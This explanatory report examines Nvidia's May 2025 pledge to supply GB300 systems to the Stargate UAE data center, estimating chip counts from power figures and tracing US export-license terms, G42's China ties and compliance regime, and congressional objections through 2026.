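# Nvidia's May 2025 commitment to supply GB300 systems to Stargate UAE

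## What did Nvidia and its partners promise in May 2025?

Stargate UAE is a planned AI data center in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with an intended capacity of 1 gigawatt. Six companies announced it on 22 May 2025. One of them, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was to supply the computing hardware, a product called GB300. Nvidia needed an American export license to send that hardware to the UAE. In May 2025, the project had only been announced. No export license had been granted, no hardware had been shipped, and no cluster was working.

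### The hardware and the companies

An AI data center consists mostly of GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. GB300 combines Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU, which does the AI arithmetic, with its Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software and supplies the GPUs with data. Customers buy GB300 systems by the rack, a cabinet that works as one machine. According to Nvidia's specification, the standard rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, with fast links that let the GPUs work on one AI model together. The server maker Lenovo, which sells its own version, divides the rack into 18 trays. Each tray holds two modules, and each module has one Grace CPU and two GPUs.

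People use the name "GB300" for all of these. Lenovo's parts list uses it for the module, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build gigawatt Stargate data center in the UAE* (2025) uses it for the whole 72-GPU system. Others write about "GB300 processors", which most naturally means single GPUs. In the counts below, a "chip" is one Blackwell Ultra GPU, so a module has two chips and a rack has 72.

Developers usually describe a data center by its electric power, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). The power supply and cooling limit what the building can run, and they stay in place when the chips change with each product generation. According to SiliconANGLE, one gigawatt is about the electricity use of 700,000 homes.

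G42, the builder, is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose past ties to China had long worried US officials. According to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025), its shareholders include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, the UAE's ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and runs Stargate, a program to build very large data centers that began in the United States in January 2025. Oracle rents out computing power over the internet, and Cisco makes networking equipment. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had launched the American Stargate with OpenAI and Oracle.

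### Two announcements a week apart

The governments made the first announcement. On 15 May 2025, during a tour of the Gulf, President Donald Trump joined the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, at the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt, 10-square-mile campus for AI data centers in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42 as the builder and "several US companies" as its partners in running the site. The campus came under a new framework between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

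That announcement included some general conditions. The UAE committed to "stringent measures" against diversion, the unauthorized movement of exported chips to a user or country. The two governments were to improve checks on who uses the computers. They reserved the computing capacity for approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Microsoft, that run data centers on the largest scale. Nvidia's role was still unconfirmed. According to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*, neither the White House nor the State Department indicated whose chips the campus would use.

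A week later, the companies announced Stargate UAE, the cluster that would use the first gigawatt. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) contains their joint release, which divides the work in two sentences. G42 will build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Cisco will offer security and network connections. SoftBank is listed as a participant but has no stated task. Nvidia's entire commitment, made in a subordinate clause, is that it "will supply the latest NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GB300 systems".

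The release does not give the number of chips or racks, the price, the buyer, or a delivery deadline for Nvidia. The only date is for the cluster. The partners expected its first 200 megawatts to "go live in 2026" but gave no timeframe for the full gigawatt, as Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* noted. They set no conditions on Nvidia's supply and did not mention export licenses, which were legally required anyway. A quotation from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about powering the country's "bold vision" adds no terms.

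It is also unclear how much of the gigawatt the clause about Nvidia covers. Taken literally, the clause means that GB300 systems go into the whole cluster. But Nvidia releases new products every year, and the last 800 megawatts had no completion date, so it would be odd to fill them with 2025 hardware. It is easiest to hold Nvidia to the promise for the first 200 megawatts.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names Nvidia as one of the partners but does not mention GB300. OpenAI gave more space to the other half of the deal, an Emirati investment in Stargate's American data centers, and thanked Trump for his support "in making it possible".

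GB300 was barely on the market. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May 2025, finance chief Colette Kress said the major cloud companies had begun receiving sample systems that month and that she expected production shipments to start later in the quarter. Huang recalled joining Trump to announce the 5-gigawatt campus. Neither gave a quantity or value for the Emirati business in their prepared remarks. NVIDIA's written results from the same day (2025) mentioned Stargate UAE in one line of a long list of highlights, also without a figure.

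### What the partners signed

The announcement was based on a memorandum of understanding that Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed along with G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank (Cisco, 2025). According to Cisco's summary, the memorandum "envisions" a data center with a "target capacity" of 1 gigawatt, of which 200 megawatts are due in 2026.

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do. Some contain binding clauses, such as those on confidentiality, but the main commercial obligations normally wait for later contracts. A purchase contract for GB300 systems would set the buyer, the number of racks, the price, the delivery schedule, and who bears the loss if the US government refuses a license. Without such a contract, the customer generally has no legal claim to delivery and Nvidia has none to payment.

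The partners' announcements do not reproduce the memorandum, so its terms may be firmer than Cisco's summary suggests. However, Cisco warned investors that the timing and even the "consummation" of its plans in the UAE could differ materially from its predictions. The public evidence supports calling Nvidia's May 2025 commitment a statement of intent, with a named product and a named project, but not an order.

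### How many chips 200 megawatts can run

Since the partners gave only the power, anyone who wanted a chip count had to derive it. Reuters did so on the day of the announcement, in a report that appeared as The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. It used an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a GB300 rack with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. The steps are short:

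1. 200 megawatts is 200,000 kilowatts.
2. 200,000 divided by 140 gives about 1,430 racks.
3. 1,430 racks with 72 chips each hold about 103,000 chips.

Reuters rounded this to 1,400 racks and 100,000 chips. One gigawatt is five times as much power, enough for about 7,140 racks or 514,000 chips.

The result depends on what counts as the rack's power. Lenovo rates its version at 135 kilowatts in normal operation and up to 155 at peak. The racks also need switches, storage and management computers in nearby cabinets. Including this equipment, a cluster of 128 GB300 racks, with 9,216 chips, needs 19.6 megawatts in steady use and 21.2 at peak, according to *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (Yang, 2025). That is 153 and 166 kilowatts per 72-chip rack.

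| What the power figure includes | Kilowatts per 72 chips | Chips on 200 megawatts | Chips on 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack, normal operation | 135 | 107,000 | 533,000 |
| GB300 rack, TrendForce's estimate | 140 | 103,000 | 514,000 |
| Rack and supporting equipment, steady use | 153 | 94,000 | 470,000 |
| GB300 rack, peak | 155 | 93,000 | 465,000 |
| Rack and supporting equipment, peak | 166 | 87,000 | 435,000 |

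The first phase could therefore have about 87,000 to 107,000 chips, or 1,200 to 1,500 racks. The rows that include supporting equipment are more realistic, and by those estimates Reuters' round figure of 100,000 is slightly high.

All the rows assume that the full 200 megawatts reach the computers. If the partners meant the whole site's consumption, some of that power would go to pumps, chillers and lighting, and a site that used a tenth of its power on them would run a tenth fewer chips. The phrase "1-gigawatt compute cluster" in the release suggests that the figure covers only the computers. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, also treats the 200 megawatts as power for computing equipment alone.

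Epoch AI puts the first phase at 253,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning the computing power of that many H100s, an older Nvidia chip. With about 100,000 GB300 chips in the building, each would count for roughly two and a half H100s. Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100-equivalents for the full gigawatt, which is eight times the first phase's computing power on five times the electricity. That implies more efficient chips in the later buildings, which is another reason to doubt that GB300 would fill the whole cluster.

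SiliconANGLE applied Reuters' figure of 100,000 chips to the full gigawatt, and so understated the size of the finished cluster by a factor of about five. The size of a later US approval of chip sales to G42 is also ambiguous. The Commerce Department expressed it as computing power equal to 35,000 GB300 processors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). If a "processor" is one chip, that is 486 racks drawing about 68 megawatts at TrendForce's rate. If it is a module, both numbers double.

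### The figure of 500,000 chips a year

Bloomberg reported a much larger number before either announcement. In *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, published on 13 May 2025, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) wrote that the Trump administration was considering a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. The reporters' unnamed sources said the terms were still being negotiated and could change.

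Two days later, Reuters gave much the same account, citing two unnamed sources who described a preliminary agreement. In the version Malay Mail carried, G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, and the arrangement might last until 2030. G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. One source said opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day.

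The 500,000 figure was a ceiling on the whole country's imports in a leaked draft. It appears in neither the 22 May release nor Cisco's account of the memorandum, and Nvidia declined to comment on it to Reuters. Later articles often made it sound more definite. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described a "guaranteed import quota", and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* described a May agreement that allowed purchases of up to 500,000 a year. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* kept the word "preliminary", which fits the original reporting better.

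By the same power arithmetic, a single year's imports at that level would be about enough to fill all of Stargate UAE, and G42's fifth would be about enough for the first 200 megawatts. G42's 100,000 chips a year are not necessarily the same chips as the 100,000 in the first phase, because the first number came from people who knew of a draft agreement and the second from dividing megawatts by kilowatts. Since the partners did not identify the buyer of the GB300 systems, the chips for Stargate UAE might have counted against G42's share or against the American companies' much larger one. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* listed the division of the chips among the open questions, along with what role G42 would play in managing chips it did not own. The definition of an "advanced" chip was also unsettled. One of Reuters' sources expected a working group of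 the two governments to decide that later, along with the security requirements.

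## Which export-license and security terms applied?

Nvidia needed an export license because of how the US government classified the UAE. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into Country Groups, which determine the export restrictions and exceptions that apply to each. Until July 2026 the UAE was in groups D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which concerns missile technology. BIS required a license, which is permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient, for exports of the most advanced chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country was also in one of the favored groups, A:5 and A:6. The UAE was in neither favored group, so its D:4 listing triggered the requirement.

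In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for these chips to the whole world. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, nine days before the partners announced Stargate UAE, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it. Nvidia still needed a license to sell these chips to the UAE. As the law firm Covington explains, BIS went back to enforcing the requirement as it had stood before January, which already covered group D:4.

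According to Covington, the government had still not legally withdrawn the Diffusion Rule when BIS changed the UAE's status in July 2026, although Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the rule as rescinded on the eve of Trump's Gulf tour. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, and BIS later used it.

### What the governments agreed in May 2025

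The two governments described their agreement in several short texts, but neither appears to have published the agreement itself. The clearest public term is the UAE's commitment to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). That would mean another gigawatt in the United States to match Stargate UAE alone, or another five gigawatts to match the whole campus. The White House tied this commitment to a wider Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

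The deal also gave American companies their role in running and using the campus. The joint text in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "robust US security standards" for the data center without naming them. According to the White House text quoted by MEED, the UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones.

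These safeguards have to cover remote access as well as diversion. A Chinese company could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi over a network without any chip leaving the data center. Counting chips would not detect this, so someone also has to check the customers. The published terms address remote access only with a promise of better checks on users. An Emirati account, UAE Perspectives (2025), also lists regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments.

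The public texts set no chip quota, despite reports of one for 500,000 chips a year. They also specify no share for G42, no timetable for the matching investment and no penalty for missing it.

Press reports give some idea of how the investment term worked. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Washington had approved chip exports to the UAE worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), which recounts the Bloomberg story, approval came after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments of an unspecified amount. G42 was left out and kept negotiating. Oracle is one of the two operators of Stargate UAE, so licenses issued to it could in principle have covered chips for part of the cluster, but the Semafor article does not link the licenses to the project.

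### The November 2025 authorization

G42 received its own approval on 19 November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorized exports of "advanced American semiconductors" to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Both could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". In *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg that each company got 35,000, though the department's wording could also be read as 35,000 between them.

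This wording left G42 a good deal of freedom. "Up to" sets a ceiling, and "equivalent" measures the allowance in computing power, so G42 could presumably buy a larger number of weaker chips. The authorization covers American semiconductors, with the GB300 as the unit of measure, so some of the allowance could go to other American chipmakers. G42 was already building ties with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor. Commerce also did not reserve the chips for Stargate UAE, although G42 (2025) named the cluster the next day among the projects that the approval would speed up.

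Commerce's wording also suggests that each GB300 in the count is one GPU rather than a module with two. Blackwell is Nvidia's name for the GPU, so "Blackwell chips" most naturally means single GPUs. Just Security's estimate that 35,000 of them would fill a 100-megawatt data center fits this reading. It works out to about 206 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, which is more than a rack and its supporting equipment draw but plausible for a whole site with cooling. If each GB300 counted were a module with two GPUs, the figure would be 103 kilowatts per rack, well below what Lenovo and TrendForce give for the rack alone.

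If the unit is a single GPU, the authorization covers between a third and two-fifths of the 87,000 to 107,000 chips that 200 megawatts can run. If it is a module, the share rises to between two-thirds and four-fifths. Either way, G42 could not have filled the first phase of Stargate UAE with GB300s from this authorization alone. It needed another permission, or chips that arrived under an American company's license. (The error can also run the other way. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes the approval as covering 35,000 "systems". If a system is a rack, that is 2.5 million chips, enough for roughly the entire 5-gigawatt campus.)

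Commerce made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. BIS, which would monitor compliance, was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements when Commerce announced the approval, so some details may have been unsettled. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that Bloomberg's sources declined to describe the specific security conditions. BIS does not normally publish licenses. Outsiders therefore know that G42 had to report to BIS, but not what it had to report, how often, or what would count as a breach.

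### G42's compliance system

G42 says it cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments backed. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement contains binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. G42 had already obtained licenses for Nvidia chips during the Biden administration because of these protections.

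According to Semafor, G42 built the data centers using only hardware from Western countries, to avoid a Chinese backdoor. The company keeps the computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, because an attacker might otherwise get in through a poorly protected thermostat or camera. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there. Its staff watch how much computing each customer uses, since a sudden rise might mean someone is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

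G42 calls the whole arrangement its Regulated Technology Environment and has described it as a secure computing framework, developed with guidance from both governments and in line with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. In early 2026 it announced the addition of a "Common Operating Picture" that would continuously show where the regulated chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. Location checks would help detect diversion. G42 also intends to track remote use cryptographically down to the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes.

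If the system works, it would go well beyond an ordinary export license, under which a government relies mostly on paperwork and occasional inspections. But G42 announced it as an intention, and the embassy still describes it as a pilot. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, welcomed the system before Congress in February 2026 and called it voluntary. A voluntary system is evidence that G42 is willing to cooperate, but it is a weaker guarantee than a license condition, which BIS can penalize a company for breaking. The accounts from G42 and the embassy include no audit results, so they are better evidence of how the safeguards are designed than of how well they work.

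### The July 2026 rule

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July 2026. It moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes close American allies.

The move alone would have ended the license requirement for Nvidia's chips, because BIS was enforcing it only in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement for advanced chips sent to the UAE or transferred within it. Covington points out that, for the top class of chips, the legal basis is the worldwide requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had added to the regulations. The administration had called off that rule in May 2025 but was now relying on part of it for the UAE alone.

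BIS then made an exception for recipients on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export rules. They can receive advanced chips without a license. The list has three kinds of entry:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- G42 and Core42, its cloud and AI infrastructure subsidiary.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, along with their subsidiaries.

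The American companies' approval has no expiry date. They may also receive other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data center, under a broader exception. G42 and Core42 have approval for advanced computing items only, and it expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explained that the two must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply to keep their approval. The rule does not define "U.S. company". The term could mean incorporation in the United States, a headquarters there, majority American ownership, or some combination, and G42's options depend heavily on which meaning applies.

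The license exemption applies only if "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the list. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and an end user is a party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. If even one end user is unlisted, the shipment requires a license, even if the buyer is approved. The exporter has to check that these parties are listed. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) also advises companies to continue their full reviews of restricted parties, end uses and sanctions.

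Restrictions on particular uses and users remain, regardless of who is on the list. According to Covington, exporters still need a license for chips destined for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. They also need one for chips intended to train AI models for such companies, if they know or have reason to know that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

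Sources disagree about how much protection this leaves. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* objects to news coverage that said the rule abolished licenses for the country, since BIS still has to approve recipients by name. Just Security is more worried that approval now lets G42 buy without the security conditions, including limits on Chinese remote access, that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments.

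Both are right about the text, but Just Security's point matters more for Stargate UAE because the most important companies are already on the list. The remaining use restrictions also do not clearly replace the lost conditions. A Chinese firm that rents chips for ordinary commercial work may not count as an end user, because it never receives them, and its work is not for weapons or military intelligence. G42's own customer checks could still stop such a firm, but BIS would have less power to insist on those checks, at least for chips that arrive under the new exemption.

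The investment term remained in a looser form. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure, but the rule itself does not make a place on the list conditional on those investments.

### Who would need a license at Stargate UAE

The partners have not named the consignee for the cluster's chips. G42 is the most likely consignee for at least some of them, since it is building the cluster, received the November authorization and told Semafor it was ready to own advanced chips as well as house them. Oracle or OpenAI could receive chips instead. The choice makes little difference for now because all three are on the list, but it would matter a lot if G42's approval lapsed.

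| Who receives the racks | Who uses them | Until 6 April 2027 | Afterwards, if G42's approval lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 or Core42 | OpenAI and Oracle | No license | License |
| OpenAI or Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle | No license | No license |
| OpenAI or Oracle | OpenAI, Oracle and G42 | No license | License |
| Any of these | Also an unlisted end user | License | License |

This table leaves aside the restrictions on particular uses, which could require a license in any row.

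A lapse would not by itself shut down the cluster, because the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within the UAE, not to chips already running in a G42 building. It would affect new deliveries, possibly including replacement hardware, so the later 800 megawatts are more exposed than the first 200. G42 could still apply for an ordinary license, as it did in 2025, though that one came about six months after the May announcement. The partners could also make Oracle or OpenAI the consignee, but this would work only if G42 was not listed as an end user and nobody later transferred the racks to G42, since that would need permission too.

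### The talks on American ownership

G42 seems to be taking the deadline seriously. On 15 July 2026, the day after the rule was published, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials had promised G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners.

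On 4 September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to The Next Web's account of the story, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the options included an American majority shareholder and a new company in the United States, but nobody had made a final decision. A G42 representative said the company did not comment on confidential discussions. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported separate talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*.

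Two American investors, Microsoft and Silver Lake, already hold stakes in G42. A majority sale would be a much bigger step, because foreigners would control a company that the UAE treats as its national AI champion and that the president's brother chairs. Forming a new American company instead might let the Emirati owners keep more control, but whether BIS would accept it depends on the missing definition.

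G42 and Core42 can apply to stay on the BIS list as Emirati companies, without a sale. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, would have 30 days to decide. BIS can also amend the list whoever owns G42, so The Next Web's argument that American ownership is the only structure that would not need renewing seems too strong.

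## Why did members of Congress object, and how were they answered?

Objections in Congress to the May 2025 deal began with G42's history. Republicans and Democrats had been asking since at least January 2024 whether the company might pass American technology to China. The strength of their case depends on how much of that history is proven and how far G42 has actually separated from its Chinese partners.

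### G42's record with China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) made much of the case in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024. Its chairman, the Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher, wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He asked her to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, a BIS blacklist of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods.

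Gallagher wrote that G42 had active relationships with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and the genetics company BGI, both under American restrictions. He also linked G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, to the Emirati spyware developer DarkMatter and a related company in Beijing. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), warned that American companies dealing with G42 risked Chinese theft of their technology. It named OpenAI, now a partner in Stargate UAE, as one of those companies.

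Gallagher cited public records and press reports for some of this. For the claims about Xiao's network of companies, he relied partly on documents that the committee had reviewed but did not attach. The letter makes a good case for an investigation, but it gives no instance of G42 sending American chips to China.

The most serious allegations come from unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had supplied technology to Huawei, and that China used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's account of the story, the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that intercepted communications showed China planning to steal American technology and AI algorithms through its relationship with G42. Neither report describes chips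 being diverted, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind them.

G42 says it cut its Chinese ties in November 2023. It removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese holdings. According to The Jerusalem Post, these changes made it easier for Microsoft to invest in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Some critics were not persuaded. A letter from House Oversight Democrats cites a Reuters report that Republican lawmakers were still worried about the Microsoft deal in July 2024, and an opinion article in The Cipher Brief asserts that G42 "retains close ties" to Huawei and BGI.

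The separation is probably real, at least for equipment and shareholdings, because G42 had a strong commercial reason to carry it out and Microsoft had a strong reason to check. Personal and research contacts are much harder to verify. BIS sided with G42, putting it on the approved-entity list two and a half years after Gallagher proposed blacklisting it.

### Who objected in May 2025

Seven Democrats responded on 16 May, the day after Trump helped unveil the Abu Dhabi campus, with a joint statement, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump's Middle East AI* (2025). It carried some weight because Mark Warner was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and Jim Himes was the senior Democrat on its House counterpart.

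Three days later, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren led eight Democratic senators in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The text is in Senate Democrats' *Trump's Middle East Chip Deals Are the 'Art Of The Steal'*. Three senators signed both documents, so twelve members signed in all. No Republican signed either one, although Republicans had led the criticism of G42 in 2024.

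Both documents came out before the companies announced Stargate UAE. The signers objected to the wider chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, relying on press reports of very large numbers of chips. The Schumer–Warren letter refers to "millions" of chips, whereas the first phase of Stargate UAE needs about 100,000.

### Could the chips be diverted?

The Schumer–Warren group argued that the deals lacked safeguards to keep the chips from reaching China or Russia. They pointed out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had worked with Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built relationships with Chinese military universities.

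David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that modern AI systems are hard to smuggle and easy to count. This is a fairly good answer for a site like Stargate UAE, because the first phase would have 1,200 to 1,500 racks in a known place, and an inspector could count them quickly. But each rack holds 18 removable trays with four GPUs each, so a thief could take trays without moving the rack. A proper inspection would have to cover some 22,000 to 27,000 trays, and chips can also disappear before they reach the building.

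Counting also requires someone with the right to enter. Commerce could demand that in a license, but G42 no longer needs one. Warren asked Lutnick in a letter of 5 August 2026 how BIS would now deal with diversion (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She described the UAE as a longstanding transshipment hub, a place through which traders reroute controlled goods. She also wrote that it was the only country in group A:5 that belonged to none of the four international export control regimes.

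Some government experts apparently shared her concern. According to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department before it issued the July 2026 rule. Politico's sources were three former officials and two other people, all unnamed.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since weakened the claim that size prevents smuggling. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told senators on 3 December 2026 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He was talking about China and may have meant computers smaller than a GB300 rack, so his statement is not evidence that anyone has diverted one from Abu Dhabi.

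Jensen Huang said in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia's main technical answer is Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialize in renting out AI computing, to use the software. Core42 might count as a neocloud, in which case Nvidia would be restoring by contract some of the oversight that BIS gave up.

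### Could Chinese users rent them?

None of this does much to prevent remote access, which doesn't require moving the chips. Warner's group opposed exports to anyone who would give China such access, and Schumer and Warren's group warned that the Chinese military could train models in Gulf data centers and use those models against American troops.

G42's reply is more relevant, because G42 controls who gets an account and its compliance system covers customers as well as hardware. But G42 runs that system itself, so the system's value depends on how far one trusts G42, which is what Congress was arguing about. An outside auditor with access to customer records could settle much of that dispute.

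Huang's written statement covers smuggling and diversion but not remote access. The committee's chairman, the South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, raised remote access at the hearing, citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He did not name the UAE, but the method would work equally well there.

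### Would America lose computing capacity?

The Democrats also made an economic argument, which would apply even if no Chinese user ever touched the chips. It has two parts.

Schumer, Warren and their colleagues noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were backlogged until the end of 2025, so every chip sent to the Gulf would push an American customer, probably a start-up, further back in the line. Warner's group feared that the United States could come to rely on the Middle East for AI as it relies on Taiwan for chips and once relied on the Gulf for oil.

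The administration could point to the UAE's promise of matching investments in American data centers, which addresses the fear that investment would move abroad. But the promise doesn't address the scarcity of chips. A matching data center in Texas would need chips too, so if chips are the bottleneck, a second gigawatt of capacity would lengthen the wait for them.

Huang accepts the Democrats' principle, saying in his written statement that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia nevertheless lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Warren and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks to put a version of that principle into law. It would have given American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern. The Senate passed an early version in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but according to Faisal, Nvidia got it removed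 with White House support.

The partners' best reply to the objection about dependence on a foreign state is that American companies would operate Stargate UAE and use much of its capacity, so the UAE would have less control over the computing than "offshoring" suggests. But the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE controls the power and the land, and Iran threatened the site in 2026.

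### Would Huawei have filled the gap?

Supporters of the deal also argued that refusing it would itself create a security risk, because the UAE would turn to China and Huawei would take the market. In March 2026, Sacks called the decision to let the UAE buy the chips a turning point in making American technology the standard, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

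Warner's group had already rejected the argument, writing that China made fewer chips in total than the deals offered and that each was worse than its American equivalent. If the group was right about the quantities, Huawei could not have supplied a cluster like Stargate UAE in 2025. G42 also gave up Chinese partners to get American technology, which is hard to explain if Huawei offered a good substitute.

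The argument is stronger over a longer period. Chinese chips will improve, and customers who build their software around Nvidia's products are hard to win back. This is a reason to sell to the UAE on some terms, but it doesn't settle what those terms should be. The same lack of alternatives that made G42 give up Huawei would probably have let Washington insist on audits and limits on remote access.

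### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

Democrats have also questioned the administration's motives. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In a Senate speech on 5 February, Warren cited reports that the price was half a billion dollars and that one of Trump's sons signed the deal four days before the inauguration (*Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor*, 2026). Of the first payments, $187 million was reportedly to go to Trump family companies and $31 million to entities connected to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

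Witkoff had helped found World Liberty in 2024. Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office called him a "chief architect" of the chip deal in a letter. In September 2025, before the stake was public, Warren and Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin asked for an investigation of Witkoff and Sacks over reported links between the chip agreement and World Liberty, according to The Hill.

In a second transaction, the Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1 is a digital token meant to hold the value of one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin typically invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

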